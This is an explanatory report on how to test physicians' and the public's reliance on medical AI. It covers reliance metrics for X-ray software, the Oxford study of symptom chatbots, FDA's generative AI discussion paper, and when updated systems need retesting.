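| | Physician alone | Physician with the software |
|---|---|---|
| **Software is right (90 cases)** | 72 right | 87 right |
| **Software is wrong (10 cases)** | 8 right | 3 right |
| **Total (100 cases)** | 80 right | 90 right |

The reader study would be a success, since the physicians' overall accuracy rises from 80 to 90 percent. Out of 100 cases, they get 15 more right when the software is correct, but in the 10 cases where it is wrong, they get only 3 right instead of 8.

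If the physicians never abandoned a right answer or corrected a wrong one when the software agreed with them, RAIR is 15 out of 18, or 83 percent, and RSR is 3 out of 8, or 38 percent.

The software alone would also have got 90 cases right. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) describes a framework by Schemmer and colleagues in which reliance is appropriate only if the team achieves *complementary team performance*, which means doing better than either the person or the AI alone. This team does no better than the software because the physicians catch three of its mistakes but reject three of its correct answers.

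The software may still do more good than harm. A regulator who rejected it because of the 5 lost cases would also give up the 15 gained ones, and those patients matter just as much. If all errors are equally harmful, the software is clearly beneficial. It does net harm only if the average lost case does more than three times as much harm as the average gained case prevents. That could happen if most of the gained cases were avoided false alarms, each sparing a patient a CT scan, and most of the lost cases were collapsed lungs that physicians would have found without the software.

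The trade also depends on the software remaining as accurate as it was in the study. Alone, the physicians are right 80 percent of the time whether or not the software is. With it, they are right in 97 percent of the cases it gets right (87 of 90) and 30 percent of those it gets wrong. If *a* is the software's accuracy and the physicians' behaviour stays the same, they break even when:

0.967*a* + 0.30(1 − *a*) = 0.80

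The solution is *a* = 0.75. At a hospital where older X-ray equipment reduced the software's accuracy to 70 percent, physicians would be right 77 percent of the time with the software and 80 percent without it. Physicians with a higher RSR would be better protected against such a decline. The company may not notice the decline unless it also checks reliance in live use.

It also matters which patients end up worse off. The five cases might be scattered at random, or they might nearly all be small collapses at the top of the lung in tall young men. If so, the average hides a group of patients who would be better off if their physicians switched the software off. The company could respond by withholding the output for such patients, or by giving physicians a specific warning and testing whether it works.

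Finally, a favourable balance does not justify losses that a different screen would prevent. Under FDA's approach to remaining risk, a manufacturer must first show that further reduction is impracticable, and that requirement makes sense here too. If a redesign keeps the 15 gains and reduces the losses from 5 to 2, the company should adopt it. If every redesign that prevents a loss also gives up several gains, the original design is much easier to defend. Even then, the company should not describe the physician as a reliable safeguard against the software's errors, because the physicians in its own study caught only 3 out of 10.

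### How many judgements a comparison needs

To show that a redesign reduces over-reliance, the company has to compare it with the original. Suppose physicians currently abandon a right answer in 40 percent of the cases where the software contradicts it with a wrong one (an RSR of 60 percent), and the company hopes a new screen will lower that abandonment rate to 25 percent. It wants an 80 percent chance of detecting an improvement of that size (80 percent *power*) at the usual 5 percent significance level.

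With *p*₁ = 0.40, *p*₂ = 0.25 and an average *p̄* of 0.325, the standard formula for the number of independent judgements in each group is:

*n* = [1.96√(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)² ≈ 152

The company could recruit 152 physicians per group and show each of them one wrong output, but physicians are expensive. It would be cheaper to show each physician several. Judgements by the same person are not independent, however, because some people are more trusting than others. The *design effect* corrects for this. If each physician judges *m* wrong outputs and the correlation between one physician's judgements is ρ, the required number of judgements rises by a factor of:

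1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

With eight wrong outputs each and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.7. The company then needs 152 × 1.7, or about 258 judgements per group, which means 33 physicians. Both groups together need 66. The table shows how the number per group changes:

| Wrong outputs judged by each physician | Physicians per group if ρ = 0.1 | Physicians per group if ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 152 | 152 |
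| 4 | 50 | 73 |
| 8 | 33 | 59 |
| 20 | 23 | 51 |

Each additional wrong output helps less than the one before. With a correlation of 0.1, the company would need at least 16 physicians per group no matter how many X-rays each one read. The company won't know the correlation in advance, so it should estimate this value from formative work or assume a high one.

These numbers are also somewhat optimistic. Over-reliance in this sense is possible only when the physician starts with the right answer. If physicians working alone correctly read 80 percent of the X-rays that the software gets wrong, each has to see ten wrong outputs to provide eight usable judgements. If everyone sees the same ten, the result may reflect those particular X-rays more than the software's errors in general. A better design gives each physician a different selection from a larger pool.

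A company with only one design can use the same reasoning to estimate how often users over-rely on the AI. If 33 physicians provide eight usable judgements each and abandon the right answer in 25 percent of them, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 18 to 32 percent. A test with 15 users who each see one wrong output would give a much wider interval.

### Choices that can bias the result

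A company can follow all these steps and still produce a misleading figure, intentionally or not. Most of the likely mistakes make over-reliance look rarer than it is.

#### Too many wrong outputs

If the software is wrong about one X-ray in ten, a physician has to read 100 X-rays to see ten wrong outputs, which takes an hour and 40 minutes at a minute each. A test with ten wrong outputs in 25 X-rays would be shorter, but physicians would soon notice that the software was unreliable and start checking everything. That would lower over-reliance and raise under-reliance, so neither figure would apply to the real product.

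Even one wrong output in ten is too many when testing for missed pneumothoraces. In the hospital described earlier, the software missed 20 in 20,000 X-rays, or one in 1,000, and no test can reproduce that rate. The company can at least begin the session with a long run of correct outputs and report the responses to the first wrong one separately, since physicians will have had no reason to become suspicious by then. It could also assign physicians at random to sessions with different error rates. If over-reliance is 20 percent when a quarter of the outputs are wrong and 35 percent when a tenth are, it is probably above 35 percent in real use, where errors are rarer.

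#### Judging alone first

People who write down an answer before seeing the AI's output may defend that answer, and they will have looked at the X-ray more carefully than someone who glances at it and then at the AI's outline. If the real product shows its output immediately, a test that asks for a judgement first measures reliance on a safer product than the one users will get.

The pneumothorax software avoids this problem if it withholds its output until the physician has recorded a reading, which is one of the risk controls in the company's analysis. But if a hurried physician enters "no pneumothorax" every time just to see the score, the data will look as if the software often corrected the physician's first judgement, when the physician never made one. Very short reading times and long runs of identical first answers would reveal this.

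A separate control group makes the first judgement unnecessary. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) randomly assigned online participants to five groups, one with no AI and four with different kinds of AI assistance. Participants estimated the probability that each of four people earned more than the median income. In a test with physicians, the company could compare the groups' accuracy on the X-rays that the software gets wrong. If accuracy were 80 percent without the software and 30 percent with it, the difference would reveal the harm. But the company would need more physicians, and it couldn't calculate either ratio for an individual because it wouldn't know what that person would have answered alone.

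A two-week gap between the sessions, as in the pathology experiment, preserves the comparison within each person and lets the second session resemble normal use. But people's answers drift over time, so some participants should do both sessions without the AI to measure the drift.

#### Knowing about the test

Physicians who know that researchers are recording their mistakes are likely to be more careful than they would be on a night shift. If they read in the consent form that the study is about over-reliance on AI, they will also look for planted errors. If an ethics committee agrees, the company can instead describe it as a study of how physicians use diagnostic software and explain the details afterwards.

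Participants can also be less diligent in a study than at work. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that this may have happened in theirs, since the web page gave no clinical background and no patient's treatment depended on the answer. Realistic patient histories and a required treatment decision would help. The company should not assume that the two effects cancel out.

#### Errors that are too easy to spot

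The test should use real software errors, as Rosbach and colleagues did. An employee who invents a false outline might draw it in the middle of a healthy lung, where any physician would reject it. The software's real mistakes are more persuasive because they tend to occur where something in the image does look like a collapse. The company should select them at random from X-rays it did not use to develop the model, and include false outlines with a score of 96 as well as those that barely reach 50.

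Companies can also exclude difficult cases from a test by accident. FDA's draft describes software with a quality check that rejects "low-quality" images before analysis. Some of those images may be clear but hard to interpret, so excluding them makes the product look better than it is. The same would happen in a reliance test if the company removed every X-ray on which its experts had disagreed.

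Errors can also be too hard to detect. If hardly any physician can see the collapse without help, few will begin with the right answer, and the company will have almost no cases from which to calculate RSR. The company already needs a separate group to read the X-rays unaided so that it can decide what counts as a use error. That group should therefore read them before the test. The company can then report over-reliance separately for errors that most of the group avoided and errors that only some avoided. Low over-reliance on the easy errors would show little more than that physicians reject obviously wrong outlines.

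## Testing AI chatbots with the people who will use them

The maker of the pneumothorax software can pick the X-rays for its test, look up the right diagnosis for each, and know in advance what every physician will see. A company testing a chatbot that advises people about their symptoms can also pick the cases, but it can't know in advance what people will type or how the chatbot will reply.

### Why conversation is hard to test

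A company plans a validation test around a list of critical tasks. But a chatbot's main control is a text box, and most of what can go wrong depends on what the user enters. One person asks what causes headaches, another pastes in a list of medicines, and another asks only whether stress could be the cause. No task list covers all these conversations, so the company has to choose a few situations and accept that participants will have different conversations in each.

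A chatbot can answer the same message differently at different times, so two participants in the same scenario may see different replies. An observer who sees a dangerous answer may be unable to reproduce it.

The pneumothorax software gets everything it needs from the image file, while a chatbot has only the information the user chooses to mention. People without medical training often don't know which symptoms matter. Leaving out an important one is a use error, but few users would notice they had made it.

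A chatbot's user interface is mostly the wording of its answers. A new version of the underlying model can change all of that wording while the screen stays the same, and a company that rents its model from another firm might not control when that happens.

### The Oxford experiment

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, by Bean, Payne and colleagues, tested whether chatbots help ordinary people decide what to do about symptoms. LLMs, or large language models, are the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The researchers, most of them at the University of Oxford, released the study as a preprint in April 2025, and *Nature Medicine* published it online in February 2026.

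Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and revised them until they agreed on the best course of action in each. The five options were self-care, a routine appointment with a general practitioner, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know those answers, listed the conditions that could explain each case. The underlying conditions ranged from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain. Every scenario included irrelevant details, so participants had to work out which details mattered.

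The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, without knowing which. The fourth, the control group, could use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. In each scenario, participants imagined they were the patient, chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. Each participant completed up to two scenarios, for a total of 600 answers per group.

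The researchers also gave each model the full text of the scenarios and asked it the same questions directly:

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model alone names a relevant condition** | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| **Model alone chooses the right course of action** | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| **Model mentions a relevant condition in conversation with a participant** | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |

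Participants who used these models did much worse than the models alone. In every chatbot group, fewer than 34.5 percent of answers named a relevant condition and fewer than 44.2 percent gave the right course of action. The control group had 1.76 times higher odds of naming a relevant condition than the chatbot users. The groups did not differ significantly on the course of action, and all of them tended to underestimate the urgency of the situation.

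Choosing the right course of action matters more to a patient's health than identifying the condition, and the models were mediocre at it on their own. They averaged 56 percent, so a participant who always followed a model's best answer would still have been wrong nearly half the time. On this measure, the chatbots were neither better nor worse than a web search.

### Where the conversations broke down

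Information was lost in both directions between participants and models. The models named a relevant condition in about 95 percent of cases when given the whole scenario, but in only about 69 percent of their conversations with participants. Bean and colleagues read 30 of these conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's opening message contained only part of the necessary information, and the participant mentioned further symptoms later in only 7 of those 16.

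Even more was lost after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. The models mentioned one in about 69 percent of conversations, but participants included one in less than 35 percent of final answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34 percent were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7 percent were correct, so they were hardly better than chance at picking out the right suggestions. Some may have considered a condition without typing it, so the loss was probably a little smaller than measured.

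The models also made mistakes. Two gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones when the participant supplied more detail. In one conversation, a model recommended calling both an incomplete US phone number and the Australian emergency number.

In one pair of conversations, two participants described the bleed around the brain to GPT-4o. Both mentioned a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o advised the first to lie down in a dark room and the second to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues present this as an example of inconsistency, but only the second participant had said that the headache came on suddenly, a classic sign of such a bleed. A doctor would have asked the first participant how the headache started. The advice to the first participant was wrong anyway, because the symptoms were worrying enough to need urgent attention, but a manufacturer could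 more easily fix the failure to ask.

The experiment is a limited guide to real life. Participants were paid £2.25 to imagine symptoms they had read about, and Bean and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out the stress of a real emergency. Someone in pain might describe it better than a participant working from a script, or might be too frightened to read a long answer.

### Whether stronger models would do better

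The researchers collected their data from August to October 2024, and current models are far more capable than the three they tested. They expected newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks, but were unsure whether this would help real users or widen the gap between how well a model performs alone and how well it performs with a user.

A stronger model would probably make fewer outright mistakes, such as the Australian phone number. It might also get much of the missing information by asking better questions, as a doctor does. It is harder to predict whether people would follow its advice. A model that gives one clear recommendation instead of two or three possibilities would be easier to follow, including when that recommendation is wrong.

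Medical training does not necessarily enable users to get the full benefit of an LLM. Bean and colleagues cite an experiment in which physicians with an LLM were only slightly better at diagnosis than physicians without one, and both groups did worse than the LLM alone.

So the Oxford percentages should not be used to estimate how a chatbot released in late 2026 will perform. The important finding for regulation is that the models' results alone did not predict how well people did when using them. Bean and colleagues recommend systematic testing with diverse, real users before companies deploy such systems to the public in healthcare. A company that believes its newer model has solved the problem can check by running that test.

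### Benchmark questions and simulated users

Testing with hundreds of people is slow and expensive, so developers usually rely on cheaper methods. Bean and colleagues checked whether two of these methods would have predicted their results. They added these comparisons after registering the plan for the main experiment, which makes them more exploratory.

One inexpensive way to test a model is to give it exam questions. The researchers took 236 questions about the relevant conditions from MedQA, a widely used benchmark drawn from medical licensing exams. For each model and scenario, they compared the model's score with participants' results on both measures, and the model's score was higher in 56 of the 60 comparisons. In several cases, a model scored above 80 percent on the questions while fewer than 20 percent of its users got the scenario right.

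The benchmark scores were higher than the users' results and largely uncorrelated with them, so a company could not use the benchmark to tell which situations would give people the most trouble. If the two had risen and fallen together, the higher scores would not have mattered much, because a company could have adjusted for the difference.

The other method is to have a second model play the patient. The researchers gave GPT-4o a scenario, told it to act as a patient without medical knowledge, and had it consult each of the three chatbots. In 300 such conversations, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 percent of the time and chose the right course of action 57.3 percent. Both rates were well above those of the human participants.

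The simulated patients also behaved too much alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, their ten answers about the course of action were either all right or all wrong, whereas real people given the same scenario disagreed with each other.

Bean and colleagues fitted a line through the results for each model to see whether the simulation could still identify the harder scenarios. A slope of 1 would mean that when simulated users did 10 percentage points better on a scenario, real users did too. For the course of action, the slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33. These slopes are low partly because the simulated scores jumped between 0 and 100, which flattens the line even if the scores rank the scenarios correctly. For naming conditions, the slopes were −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01, which means the simulation had no detectable predictive value.

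These slopes are imprecise because each model had only ten scenarios, and the experiment tested only one way of simulating a patient. A developer could instruct the simulated patient to forget symptoms, ask leading questions or ignore advice. But the developer would first need data from real users to know how often people do these things, and then more data to check that the improved simulation worked.

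Automated conversations are still useful for finding faults in the chatbot itself. Suppose it gives dangerous advice in one of every 50 conversations that begin with the same message. A test with 15 participants, each in one such conversation, has only a 26 percent chance of exposing the fault (1 − 0.98¹⁵). With 300 automated conversations, the chance is over 99 percent. The company can fix the faults it finds this way before it pays for participants, then test with people to learn what they leave out of their messages and what they do with the advice.

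### FDA's discussion paper

On August 18, 2026, FDA released a 26-question discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, to ask the public how it should evaluate devices that use generative AI. FDA stresses that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and sets no expectations for the evidence in future applications.

Formal policy may be years away. *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Covington, notes that FDA issued its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and that the main guidance documents followed years later. It adds that FDA did not explain which generative AI functions count as medical devices. This matters because the Oxford participants used general-purpose models. If such a chatbot is not a device, its developer has no duty under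 device law to test it with anyone, even if many people ask it about symptoms such as chest pain.

#### Two axes of risk

FDA's proposed framework places each function on two axes. One describes how independently the function acts and has four positions:

- information that does not direct the user, such as a score for the risk of future heart disease;
- information that directs the user to act, such as a strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care;
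- action under a health professional's supervision;
- fully autonomous action.

The other axis is how much harm a wrong output could cause if someone relied on it. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) gives two of FDA's examples of autonomous action: prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep throat and, at higher risk, starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

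FDA is considering whether to treat patient-facing functions as riskier because patients may lack the knowledge to recognise a wrong output (Applied Clinical Trials, *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026). Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports similar questions about generalists who use a tool in place of specialists. FDA also recognises that a chatbot conversation may start with general information and gradually become directive, and that sending too many people to hospital can be unsafe, as can sending too few.

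These refinements rightly tie the risk of an output to the user's ability to judge it. An emergency physician who doubts an outline can check it against the lung image underneath, but a person whom a chatbot has advised to rest usually has no comparable way to check the advice.

#### Testing competency

FDA is considering an approach to pre-sale evidence modelled on how doctors qualify. The manufacturer would first benchmark the device and then confirm its performance in clinical conditions, much as a doctor sits exams and then practises under supervision. It would have to evaluate the final product that users see, not just the underlying model.

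Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) lists ten subjects for benchmarking. One, communication and comprehension, includes health literacy and automation bias. Another treats false confidence as a safety failure. The inclusion of automation bias is encouraging, but benchmarking is done without patients, and automation bias occurs in users. A benchmark can show whether a chatbot sounds too sure of itself, but not how many people would believe it as a result.

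The second stage might fill that gap, depending on which method the manufacturer chooses. Innolitics describes five, in rising order of rigour:

| Method | What it would show about users |
|---|---|
| **Retrospective evaluation on real patients' inputs** | What past users typed, but not how they would respond to this chatbot |
| **Shadow deployment, with outputs hidden from care** | Little, because nobody acts on the output |
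| **Standardised patients, played by trained actors** | How the chatbot questions a patient, but not what untrained people leave out |
| **Clinicians judging real cases** | Whether the advice was good, but not necessarily whether anyone followed it |
| **Prospective study** | What real users say and do |

Shadow deployment suits the pneumothorax software better than a chatbot. The software's output doesn't depend on the physician's response, but a conversation can hardly continue if the patient never sees the replies. Actors come closer to real use, but when the script calls for it, an actor will mention that the headache came on suddenly. In the Oxford study, most failures occurred because people didn't mention such details or didn't act on what they read. Only a prospective study with ordinary users would reliably reveal both problems, and FDA doesn't expect to need one in every case.

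Such a study doesn't have to treat real patients. The Oxford experiment exposed the problem using imaginary cases. The FDA could add a simulated-use test with members of the public as a separate method, between testing with actors and the full clinical study. Its human factors guidance already describes how to run such a test.

According to Innolitics, in December 2025 FDA cleared UpDoc, a narrow, clinician-supervised LLM product that converses with patients but leaves medical decisions to a fixed protocol. This design gives the manufacturer fewer possible recommendations to test, but it still has to find out whether patients give the protocol the right information.

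### How companies, clinicians and critics responded

RAPS, the professional society for regulatory affairs, reported in *GenAI* that FDA received more than 500 comments. Reuter (2026) reported in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that they came from patients, healthcare providers and device companies.

After an FDA advisory meeting in November 2024, the industry group AdvaMed argued that FDA's existing powers were sufficient for generative AI, while the American College of Radiology wanted FDA to update its pathways to market (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*).

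The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which represents businesses, supports using the two axes to plan risk controls and evidence but opposes using them as a new system of device classes. It wants objective criteria and worked examples because two companies might otherwise describe the same chatbot differently. It agrees with FDA that adding "talk to your doctor" doesn't make an answer less directive.

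The Chamber objects to presuming that a product is riskier because patients use it. In its view, the risk depends on what happens between the output and the clinical decision, including whether a qualified person reviews the output. That is a better criterion than the user's job title, but it does little to help the maker of a symptom chatbot, because when a chatbot advises someone at two in the morning to stay at home, no qualified person reviews the decision.

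The Chamber also dislikes the word "competency", because it suggests a general, human-like ability. It would prefer to measure defined tasks, such as gathering information and recognising when a patient needs more urgent care. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts also object to the competency idea because they question FDA's authority over devices that can do a doctor's job.

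Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, considers benchmarking and clinical confirmation essentially new names for verification and validation, which device makers already do. Her main criticism is that FDA did not discuss how to write design inputs for a product whose output varies. Manufacturers derive their acceptance criteria from those inputs. For user testing, a manufacturer can partly solve this problem by writing the requirement in terms of the user's decision, such as "a person with a sudden, severe headache decides to get emergency care". That criterion applies however the chatbot words its advice.

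Provider groups are more concerned about who is held accountable for mistakes. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that they want FDA to make technology companies responsible for safety and performance, because the companies are best placed to evaluate their own tools. That argument is stronger for a chatbot that patients use without a clinician.

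There is also a dispute about when companies should provide the evidence. FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which helps companies build and submit AI devices, strongly favours this, arguing that monitoring catches failures that no earlier study could predict. Lenz notes that FDA has offered similar trades before but has been reluctant to make them. The trade has a particular weakness for symptom chatbots, because a company's logs show what the chatbot recommended but rarely show whether the user went to hospital. In the Oxford experiment, the larger loss occurred after the model had mentioned a relevant condition.

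Ruttenberg (2026), in *The FDA Is Asking the Public How to Regulate AI Medical Devices*, objects that FDA's paper does not mention neurodivergent users. Someone who takes language very literally might interpret "you may want to consider seeing a doctor" as optional, and only a test that includes such people would show that misunderstanding.

### A test plan for a symptom chatbot

Suppose a company makes a phone chatbot that asks adults about their symptoms and recommends one of the five courses of action in the Oxford study. Its test would differ from that of the pneumothorax software in nearly every respect:

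| | Pneumothorax software | Symptom chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| **Participants** | Emergency physicians, both trainees and experienced | Members of the public, including people who read poorly or are using a second language |
| **Source of the medical facts** | The X-ray | What the participant chooses to type |
| **Critical tasks** | Judging an outline, a missing outline and a score | Reporting symptoms, answering questions, understanding the advice and acting on it |
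| **Output** | Fixed in advance for each case | Different in each conversation |
| **Correct answer** | Diagnosis confirmed by a CT scan | Course of action agreed by a panel of doctors |
| **Comparison** | The same physicians without the software | A separate group using web searches or whatever they normally use |
| **Main result** | How often physicians accept wrong outputs and reject right ones | How often people choose too little care, and how often too much |

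The use-related risk analysis would include use errors that don't arise with the X-ray software. For example, a user doesn't mention that a headache began suddenly, the chatbot recommends rest, and a bleed goes untreated. A warning to "describe all your symptoms" would be a weak control, because the user doesn't know that the speed of onset is important. A better control is for the chatbot to ask how the headache began before it recommends anything.

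The company has to tell participants about their imaginary symptoms without giving them the words to type. If a written case mentions "a sudden, severe headache", many people will copy the phrase. The company could instead play a recording in which the patient describes the whole evening, and remove access to it before the conversation with the chatbot starts.

#### Locating the failure

A final decision can be wrong for several reasons, so the company should score each stage of the conversation. Suppose 100 people take part in the headache scenario:

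| | Chatbot recommends emergency care | Chatbot recommends something else |
|---|---|---|
| **Chatbot learns of the sudden onset (70 people)** | 65 | 5 |
| **Chatbot never learns of it (30 people)** | 5 | 25 |

Of the 70 people who receive the right advice, 50 decide to go to the emergency department. Of the 30 who receive the wrong advice, 4 decide to go anyway. In total, 54 of the 100 people make the right decision.

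This chatbot would have scored 93 percent (65 of 70) on a benchmark that always mentioned the sudden onset. The stages show why users did so much worse and what the company should fix. If the chatbot asked about the onset, it could prevent most of the 30 wrong recommendations. Another 20 people received the right advice but didn't follow it, which suggests a problem with how the chatbot expresses urgency. The interviewer can show these people the transcript, point to the recommendation and ask what they took it to mean.

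#### Testing people with wrong advice

To measure over-reliance, the company also needs participants to receive wrong advice, and it can't select stored errors as it would with X-rays. It could let the conversation run normally and then replace the final recommendation with a mistake the chatbot made in an earlier trial of the same scenario. The mistake would have to fit the conversation. If participants record before the conversation what they would do, the company can calculate the same reliance ratios it would use for physicians.

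Testing with the public requires more care than testing with physicians. A physician who accepts a false outline in a study is unlikely to learn bad medicine from it, but a member of the public might go home believing that a sudden headache only needs rest. The company should correct the advice before each participant leaves and have an ethics committee approve the procedure.

#### Numbers and versions

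A test with fifteen participants from each user population is too small to show that the chatbot is better than a web search. If 43 percent of people choose correctly with their usual methods and the company hopes to raise that to 53 percent, it needs about 390 independent answers per group to have the standard 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement. The Oxford study had 600. The test also needs enough participants for the dangerous cases alone, because a chatbot could improve the average by handling colds well while missing bleeds.

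The company also has to keep the model, its instructions and its settings the same throughout. If the supplier updates the model halfway through, the company will have tested two products with half the planned participants each. The company also needs a rule for technical failures. Bean and colleagues had to replace 98 participants because the models failed to respond in time, which was reasonable in an experiment about the quality of the conversations. But if people will use the chatbot in an emergency, its failure to answer is one of the problems the company is supposed to find, so the company should report those sessions and record what the participants did next.

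## Deciding when an updated or deployed system must be tested again

A manufacturer can freeze its model during a test, but it will usually want to improve the product afterwards. Even if it never changes the product, the test result slowly loses value because hospitals and physicians change.

### Why a passed test ages

When a company retrains its model on new X-rays, the new version makes different mistakes from the ones physicians faced in the test. The cases can also change while the software stays the same. If a hospital buys a different X-ray machine or starts receiving trauma patients from a wider area, the software might be wrong more often or about different patients.

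Users change with experience, and what they learn depends on which mistakes they hear about. A physician who orders a CT scan because of a false outline soon learns of the error, because the scan shows a healthy lung. But a physician who sends home a patient whose collapsed lung the software missed may never find out, since the patient may go to another hospital. Physicians could therefore come to trust the software less when it draws an outline and more when it doesn't.

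That is a conjecture about one invented device, but research on feedback makes it plausible. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), a paper on repeated interaction with AI, cites an experiment by Lu and Yin in which people who got little feedback on a model's performance used rules of thumb that could lead them to rely on it too much or too little. A one-afternoon validation test shows how physicians use software that is new to them.

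### FDA's lesion detector example

One example in FDA's 2026 submission guidance is software that helps doctors detect lesions in the digestive tract. The manufacturer improves the detection algorithm but does not change the screen. FDA places this update in the lowest submission category, which requires only a conclusion and a short summary. According to the sample text in FDA's slides, this is because the interface, labelling, training, users, uses and environments are the same, and no additional risk controls are necessary. The company therefore submits no new human factors test data.

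There is a good case for this, because a human factors validation test is meant to find flaws in the interface, and the company has already tested this one. The company still has to show that the algorithm works. The special controls for this type of software, reproduced in ETO AGORA, require clinical testing under the expected conditions of use as well as tests of the algorithm alone. Another session with 15 doctors would be a poor way to detect a modest shift in reliance, and companies would release fewer improvements if each one required a session. The company can still run a test without submitting the results.

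The statement that no additional risk controls are necessary is the weak point, because the company can't know this without considering how doctors will respond to the new pattern of outputs.

In the earlier hospital example, 200 of 20,000 chest X-rays a year show a pneumothorax, and the software outlines 180 of them. Suppose it also draws false outlines on 5 percent of the other 19,800 X-rays, or 990. The department then sees about three outlines a day, and only 15 percent of them are right. If an update cuts the false outlines to 1 percent, or 198, the department sees about one outline a day, and 48 percent are right. The outlines look the same, but a physician who has learned to dismiss them is now dismissing outlines that are right about three times as often.

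Physicians may also check less carefully when an update reduces the software's misses. Suppose the software misses 20 pneumothoraces a year, and physicians accept 40 percent of those misses and send eight patients home. An update halves the misses to ten, so the company expects, based on the algorithm's results, that four patients will be sent home. If physicians now accept 60 percent of the misses, they will send six home. The update then prevents two of these discharges a year, half as many as the company expected.

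#### An experiment with updates

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, tested what happens when an AI improves but makes errors in different cases than before. They hired online workers to play a game in which an AI called Marvin judged whether objects were defective. Workers could accept Marvin's answer, which earned 4 cents if it was right and cost 16 cents if it was wrong, or get the correct answer worked out for them and earn nothing. Marvin was right 80 percent of the time, so a worker who always accepted its answer would break even on average. To earn money, workers had to learn where Marvin failed, for example on blue squares.

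Halfway through the 150 rounds, the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy to 85 percent. For some workers, the update only removed errors, so that Marvin might now fail only on small blue squares, and these teams did better than before. For others, Marvin began to fail on objects it had previously judged correctly. These teams did worse than teams whose AI was not updated, because the workers had to learn the new pattern of errors.

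The workers had no expertise to rely on, whereas a physician can examine the lung. But the workers also saw the result after every round, which let them recover. Physicians could take much longer because they may never learn that a collapsed lung was missed. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites earlier research in which users often kept trusting a system after an update had made it worse.

Bansal and colleagues also proposed a measure that needs no users:

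compatibility = cases both versions get right ÷ cases the old version got right

Suppose the old pneumothorax software was right about 900 of 1,000 test X-rays, and the new version is right about 930. If the new version corrected 30 errors and added none, its compatibility is 100 percent. If it corrected 70 and added 40, it is still right about 930, but these include only 860 of the 900 that the old version got right, so its compatibility is 96 percent. Physicians have the most reason to trust the software on the 40 X-rays it now gets wrong, and are least prepared for it to fail on them, particularly if those X-rays all come from one kind of patient.

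When the researchers retrained models on real data about crime, credit and hospital deaths, compatibility ranged from 40 to 76 percent, even though every new model performed better overall. The retraining increased the number of training examples from 200 to 5,000, so most product updates should be less disruptive. Penalising new errors during training often improved compatibility with little loss of accuracy.

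FDA's answer is therefore reasonable for an update that removes errors, adds almost none and leaves the rate of alarms roughly unchanged. It is much less convincing for an update that shifts errors to different cases or greatly changes how often they occur. The example also assumes that the labelling stays the same. If the manual gives a detection rate and the update improves that rate, the company will probably have to change the manual. The update would then no longer fit the lowest category, and the company would have to consider whether the change affects a critical task.

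### What a change control plan covers

Some updates do not go through that flowchart because they are covered by a *predetermined change control plan*, a list of future changes that FDA reviews along with the device. Once FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission, provided it follows the methods in the plan.

FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024, reissued August 2025) divides a plan into three parts. The company describes each change, sets out how it will develop, test and release the new version, and assesses the benefits and risks, including those of all the changes together. The company must not release a version that fails the acceptance criteria unless it can resolve the failure. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that a company that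 departs from its plan risks making the device illegal to sell.

A manufacturer can't use a plan to turn its product into a different one. In one of FDA's hypothetical cases, the maker of software that checks the position of feeding tubes on chest X-rays wants to add detection of pneumothorax. The maker needs a new submission, even though the new function is as accurate as the old one.

The 2024 text covers user testing only briefly. In an appendix of example questions, FDA asks whether testing on a database is sufficient or the user needs to interact with the device. It also asks, "How may clinical usability need to be addressed for a modification?" FDA adds that not every question applies to every device. IMDRF's *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026), from an international forum of device regulators, covers telling users about changes and training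 them where necessary, but does not call for testing how they respond.

In another of FDA's examples, a company retrains intensive care software to give fewer false alarms, which is usually an improvement, while keeping its sensitivity within an agreed margin of the original. The company tests the new version on data, updates the labelling and informs users, and FDA requires no new submission. Suppose the maker of the pneumothorax software did the same, and the margin let its misses rise from 20 to 24 a year. If physicians came to trust the software more because it gave fewer false alarms, and accepted 60 percent of its misses instead of 40 percent, the number of patients sent home would rise from 8 to about 14 a year. The database test would count only the four extra misses.

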